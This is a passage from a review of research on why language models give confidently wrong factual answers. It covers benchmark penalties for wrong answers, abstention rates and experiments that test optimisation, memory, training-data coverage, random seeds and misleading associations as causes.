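Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in each test's instructions. (They give a penalty of 2 for wrong answers when the required confidence is 75%, but that penalty makes answering worthwhile from about 67%.) They want to add such rules to established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test does little if the main tests still reward guessing. A well-calibrated model could then follow one policy on every test, abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below the required confidence.

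A very small penalty is enough to discourage wild guesses. A random guess at a birthday has a 1/365 chance of being right, so any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining better. Penalties are much less effective against confident errors, because the problem is the model's confidence rather than the scoring rule. A model that is 90% sure of a wrong date will still give it under any penalty below 9 points.

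### Errors and abstentions in current models

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

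In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong and abstained or answered partially on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, which the benchmark defines as wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, was about 57% (12 out of 21). Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, so they gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions. But their net scores were below the top three, so they must have answered no more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly and left around a third or more unanswered or only partly answered.

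Which model looks better depends on the cost of an error. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 108 = −29. Either Gemini model would beat that even if it had answered only a fifth of the questions correctly. (Models might also abstain more if the instructions told them about the penalty.)

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

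Net scores have also risen quickly, so models are not just leaving blank the questions they used to get wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. The top score was 33 in its April 2026 results and 44 in September. It later rose to 67, which probably understates the improvement, because the latest version dropped questions that had become too easy and this lowered most models' scores.

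A new model can also abstain less often than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model), Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra system card gives "barely any details" about its internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of questions.

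The inevitability theorems can't explain why one model hallucinates at a rate of 57% and another at 4%. The diagonal argument, for example, applies equally to both, and would still apply if the rate were 0.004%. Developers can lower the rate by training models to answer more questions correctly or to abstain more readily. Abstaining more leaves more questions unanswered, and it works only if the model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

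## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

A language model could give a wrong birthday because training reached a poor minimum, the training text lacked the date, the network had too little capacity to store it, or the scoring rule rewarded guessing. The error looks the same in each case, but which changes to training affect it should depend on the cause.

| Suspected cause | What should change the errors | Why the result could mislead |
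|---|---|---|
| Poor minima | A new random seed; more width, longer training or a better optimiser on the same data | Extra width also adds memory, and a model that guesses may guess differently with each seed |
| Missing facts | How often each fact appears in the training text | Rare facts are also harder to store and slower to learn |
| Limited memory | The number of bits available per fact | A larger network may also be easier to train |
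| Misleading patterns | How strongly a pattern in the text points to the wrong answer | In real text, strong patterns may go with well-covered topics |
| Scoring that rewards guessing | The penalty for a wrong answer | A model can learn to abstain whatever made it uncertain |

### The same data with a better optimiser

Changing only the optimiser is the most direct test for poor minima, because the data and the architecture stay the same. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, with a newer one called Muon. After 10,000 training steps on web text, a model with 160 million parameters had a loss on held-out text of 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon.

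They also trained a model of this size to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared far more often than the rest. Both optimisers did well on the people who appeared often, but Muon did much better on the rare ones.

In a single layer that stores each fact along its own direction, plain gradient descent raises a fact's score in proportion to how often the fact appears. If 200 of 1,000 facts make up 80% of the training text, each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. One large step from zero that gives the common facts a probability of 90% then gives the rare ones only about 0.18%, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. Muon splits the gradient into perpendicular directions and gives them all equal strength, so the scores of rare facts rise about as fast as those of common ones. Adam can produce either result, depending on how the facts'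 representations overlap.

The loss of this one-layer model is convex, so it has no spurious minima where training could get stuck, and plain gradient descent would eventually learn the rare facts too. The full networks may also have differed only in how fast they learned. The experiment still shows that some errors about rare facts come from optimisation, since the facts were in the training data and the same network could store more of them.

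### More facts in the same network

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on short statements, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. Each statement had a subject, a relation and an object, and appeared once per pass through the data.

Among models trained on about 6.5 million statements, those that were larger and trained for longer hallucinated less. The best model still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on facts from its training data. On facts outside the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time.

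Adding more statements raised the error rate on familiar facts for a given network and length of training, as we would expect if memory were limited. But the models needed at least 20 passes through the training data to get close to their lowest error rates, so many of the errors after one or two passes came from unfinished learning. Limited memory may not explain the remaining 5% error rate either. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 404 million parameters could store about 120 bits per statement, which is more than many names or dates need. When Hron and colleagues always chose the most probable token instead of sampling at random, the error rate fell from about 5% to 1.5%.

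*The Cost of Compression* (2026) tests the memory explanation more directly. That explanation predicts that errors will appear once there are too few bits to store each fact exactly. The researchers taught a model independent facts through an adapter, a small set of extra weights like those in LoRA. With an adapter of fixed size, more facts led to more errors. The model could learn more facts before errors increased if the adapter was larger or the facts followed a pattern. The results match the theory in direction but not in exact numbers, and a larger adapter might also help because it is easier to train.

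### Training again with a different seed

If training falls into traps by chance, repeating it should give different errors. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs used the same text but different starting weights and batches.

Runs of the same size had nearly the same overall accuracy, except for two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss spiked during training. Individual answers varied much more between runs. By the end of training, agreement between runs on two sets of science questions had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If four answer options were equally popular, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two runs gave the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

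Networks at different but equally good minima could produce this result. Networks that haven't learned the answer could also produce it, because when two options have about the same probability, a slight difference in weights can determine which one a network outputs.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities from five of these runs. The runs' predictions grew more alike early in training, then diverged as the models began to use context. By the end of training, the predictions were similar on frequent tokens but further apart on rare ones than before training began. The larger models slowly converged again after diverging, while the smallest never did.

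Many names are probably among the rare tokens, so chance may matter most for the kind of fact that models hallucinate. The loss fell throughout, even while the runs were diverging from one another, so the divergence is not a sign that training had failed. The advantage of larger models fits both the memory explanation and the optimisation explanation.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of an older model that fills in missing words, found a similar dependence on the type of question. Changing the pretraining seed usually lowered agreement between models by only one or two percentage points on ordinary test examples, but it lowered agreement from 88% to 82% on examples designed to defeat shortcuts.

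### When different models give the same wrong answer

Models that get stuck independently should make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option, on average, 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

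Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed.

The models' agreement on wrong answers is good evidence against independent traps, but it doesn't rule out a trap that all models fall into. The one-layer transformers in the Markov experiments ended up making the same bad predictions from nearly all ordinary starting weights. Missing facts alone can't explain the agreement either. If two models guess a birthday at random and both are wrong, the chance that they choose the same date is only 1 in 364. Something must favour one wrong answer, such as a misconception in the web text that most developers use, or an option that looks right.

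The test format can exaggerate how much models agree on wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a shared error rate near zero for competition mathematics, where wrong answers can be almost anything, but 14% for a test with ten options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

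Models can also make the same errors because they share a habit, such as favoring one answer letter, rather than a belief. Ali (2026) tested 24 models on 500 multiple-choice questions and moved the options to different letters (*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*). One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, chose "A" in 81% of its replies to the original order. After accounting for overall skill, Ali looked at which questions the models tended to get right or wrong together, and found that the strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer, not the content of the question. When Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model was right in all four positions, the remaining pattern was marginal and depended on a few models.

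Free-form answers avoid this problem. When models write Rust code, they sometimes refer to modules that don't exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of the invented modules came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other inventions. The study suggests gaps in the training data as the cause but doesn't test this.

Some measures of shared error are hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. *HalluScore* (2026) found a 70% overlap between the questions on which two Qwen models hallucinated, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%. But GPT-5 also hallucinated less, so it had fewer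 errors that could overlap.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate coincidence from correlation. If two models accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they would both accept 4% of those claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 8.8%.

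The researchers tested 15 open models on five datasets and trained probes, simple classifiers that judge each claim from a model's hidden states. The correlation between models' errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the written answers, so the models seem to share more than a way of answering. However, the researchers trained the probes on the same labelled claims, which could also make the probes' errors similar. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and still 0.26 between models from different families.

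### Right answers that lose at the final step

A model can give a wrong answer even though its hidden states contain evidence for the right one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such cases in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 factual questions. They counted a failure when the first token of the right answer didn't score highest among tokens containing letters or digits.

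They used three methods to read the hidden states in the middle and later layers:

- The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer.
- A tuned reader first translates the earlier state into the form that the final layer uses.
- A trained probe learns to tell right answers from decoys, which are answers to other questions of the same kind.

A right answer counted as readable if it scored higher than all the decoys, of which there were up to eight. The logit lens could read the right answer in 23–42% of failures, the tuned reader in 33–43% and the trained probe in 27–31%. As a control, Ruscio and Thompson trained a probe with randomly chosen answers marked as correct. It ranked the right answer first in 10–15% of failures, close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight decoys, so the real probe detects something about the fact. But all three methods agreed on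 only 10–16% of failures, so whether an answer counts as readable depends partly on the method.

The final layer scores each token by multiplying the length of the token's output weight vector by the projection of the hidden state onto that vector's direction. Ruscio and Thompson call this projection the answer's support, and they raised it to the median level seen when the model answers correctly. Suppose the correct token scores 10 and another token scores 12. If raising the correct token's score by 5 also raises the other's by 1, because their directions overlap, the correct token ends up with the higher score, 15 to 13.

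This edit made the right first token win in 83–92% of failures. A random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%, and changing only the rival's support did so in 3–8%. The edit's success is not very surprising, because it uses the right answer and gives it the support of a typical winner. The edit also worked on answers that weren't readable. Readable answers were slightly harder to recover, so a readable answer isn't necessarily one that the model almost gave.

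Winning the first token often wasn't enough. When the models continued writing after the edit, only 31–38% of the full answers were correct.

The most useful evidence about causes comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format but not in another. Ruscio and Thompson had 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts for each model. They copied the hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the network. The right first token then won in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the state came from a different question. These failures are semantic illusions, because the model answers correctly when the prompt is worded differently. The fact was in the weights, so missing data or a complete failure to store it can't explain them. Weak storage still could, if the model can recall the fact only with a helpful prompt.

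Token frequency seems to play a small part in these failures. The model's average final state favoured the wrong token in 67–82% of failures, and that state tended to favour common tokens. But removing the direction linked to frequency recovered the right token in only 2–5% of failures.

### Facts that models have but don't use

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found a similar gap by testing answers rather than hidden states. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. They tested four models from different companies, each with two levels of reasoning. (Three of the companies have since released newer models.)

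The models picked the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases when the prompt gave only the two names. When the prompt also contained both scientists' profiles, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time, and six of the eight settings produced no errors.

The researchers then asked two direct questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both correctly for 76% of the items, yet chose the wrong scientist on 19% of those items. Across the eight settings, 36% to 80% of errors were on items where both direct questions were answered correctly. Lucky guesses on the direct questions could inflate these figures.

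More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%. Its weights presumably stayed the same, so most of the errors can't be due to facts it never stored. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate rose slightly with more reasoning, from 2.5% to 3.1%, although its error rates may be low because Gemini helped write the questions.

Hu and colleagues propose that frequent associations from training (priors) outweigh the evidence in the prompt. One of their example questions is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Four models were tested on 500 everyday questions of this kind, and their error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%.

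The scientist questions don't support the simplest version of this idea, that models favour famous people. In every setting, models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suggest that more specific associations are responsible, such as the link between a scientist and an award, but they couldn't measure how often these occur in the training data.

### Surnames that predict birthplaces

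A misleading association can explain high confidence better than a missing fact can. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented biographies for 20,000 fictional people and controlled how well a surname predicted facts such as birthplace. The surname determined the fact with probability ρ, and otherwise they drew the fact at random.

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 possible birthplaces. For an unfamiliar person, the city linked to the surname is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1/100, or about 90%. A perfectly calibrated model should therefore give that city 90% probability. It will be confidently wrong for one unfamiliar person in ten, and would repeat the same wrong city on most attempts. This can happen even if the training data contain no false statements and optimisation succeeds.

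In the experiments, detectors based on confidence or hidden states became much less accurate as ρ rose. Some of this loss is unavoidable because, among unfamiliar people with the same surname, the model contains no information about which guesses are wrong. A detector could still separate familiar people from unfamiliar ones.

Wang, Dong and colleagues also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As the association grew stronger, the models refused less often, and their accuracy on familiar people also fell. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better in this respect than models with 100 million.

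To look for the same effect in existing models, they used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how often the subject of a question and the subject of the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 and other models were more confident and more consistent in their answers when the overlap was greater. On two open models, detectors performed barely better than chance where the overlap was greatest. Hu and colleagues also found that detectors without outside evidence did poorly on the scientist questions, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.66. A checker that could compare both full profiles reached 0.99.

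The Wikipedia result is only a correlation, since topics that often appear together may differ in other ways. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) provides a cleaner test. The researchers grouped 100 fictional people into pairs and continued training existing models on 40 sentences about each person. They changed how often one person in each pair appeared with particular keywords, and mirrored the change for the other. The models' preferences shifted towards the more frequent association in all nine combinations of model and random seed. The total amount of text about each person stayed the same, so the change in association must have caused the shift.

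### Common pitfalls

Detectors can learn the quirks of a dataset instead of signs of falsehood. When Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accepted, it had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. Holding out test examples from the same dataset doesn't prevent this. Cherukuri and Varshney reserved 30% of each dataset for testing, but if false answers are worded differently from true ones, that difference will appear in both the training and test examples. A test can also overlap with a model's training text. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a model with 1.4 billion parameters answered all 20 biography questions correctly, while the next larger model scored 75%. The researchers suspected that the smaller model had memorised the material and left this result out of their main analysis.

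The choice of measure can also make a model seem to prefer the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments on small models whose training data contained equal amounts of correct and incorrect answers. When all the errors followed one false rule, the models preferred the correct answer in 47% of comparisons. With two false rules, this rose to 79%, but the correct answer's share of the total probability stayed at about 48%. If the correct answer has 48% and two false ones have 26% each, the correct answer wins both comparisons, yet the model gives a false answer more than half the time.

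Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. When the training data in that study contained no false rule, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 99.7% of the probability it assigned to the tested answers, while a 3.5-million-parameter model gave it only 64%. Ruscio and Thompson's edit of answer support recovered 47% of failures in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 85% in one with 14 billion.

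Ruscio and Thompson also corrected an earlier version of their paper, in which they had normalised the final hidden state twice. This error distorted their figures and led them to conclude that model families fail in different ways. Their original calculation reproduced the models' own top-scoring token in only 16–88% of checks, compared with 96–100% after the correction. Other studies of hidden states could easily run a similar check.

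The theorems' assumptions need similar checks. Hu and colleagues prove that a frequent association can outweigh the correct answer, but they assume that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. That comes close to assuming that the model ignores the deciding fact. The trapping theorem for hallucination basins assumes that layers contract, which nobody has measured at the states in question. Sharpness is correlated with persistent errors, but lower confidence could account for both.

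### A controlled experiment

In a better test, researchers would train small language models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so that they know every fact in the text. They would vary each suspected cause independently and repeat every combination with several random seeds. They would train each model until its loss had not fallen for a long time.

The most informative errors would be those a model makes about a birthday that appears often in its training data, when the model has plenty of memory and the data contains no misleading pattern. Optimisation would then be the most likely cause. To test this, researchers could train the same network on the same text with different starting weights or another optimiser. If a new run reaches a clearly lower loss and gets the birthday right, the first run failed to find a better solution that the network could represent.

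Researchers would still have to distinguish a spurious minimum from a plateau or saddle point. For small networks, Safran and Shamir's checks on the gradient and the Hessian would help. They could also change the weights slightly, resume training, and see whether the network returns to the same loss and the same false date.

To test the effect of scoring, researchers could give copies of one trained model different penalties for wrong answers. A model that is only guessing should start to abstain at a much lower penalty than one that is confident of a wrong date.

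Researchers have already done parts of this work:

| What to vary | Closest existing work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often a fact appears | Miao and Kearns | Separate control of memory and optimisation |
| Bits per fact | *The Cost of Compression*; *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* | The same measurement for facts within ordinary text |
| Misleading patterns | Wang, Dong and colleagues; *When the Wrong Key Wins* | A measure of these patterns in the training text of large models |
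| Optimiser | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | A check on whether Adam gets stuck or only learns more slowly |
| Random seed | van der Wal and colleagues; Fehlauer and colleagues | Errors on facts that appear a known number of times |
| Penalty for wrong answers | Refusal training by Wang, Dong and colleagues | A range of penalties for copies of the same model |

The full test for a spurious minimum exists only for very small networks, such as the one-layer transformer studied by Makkuva and colleagues. When training left that transformer stuck in a spurious minimum, its predictions were vague rather than confidently false.
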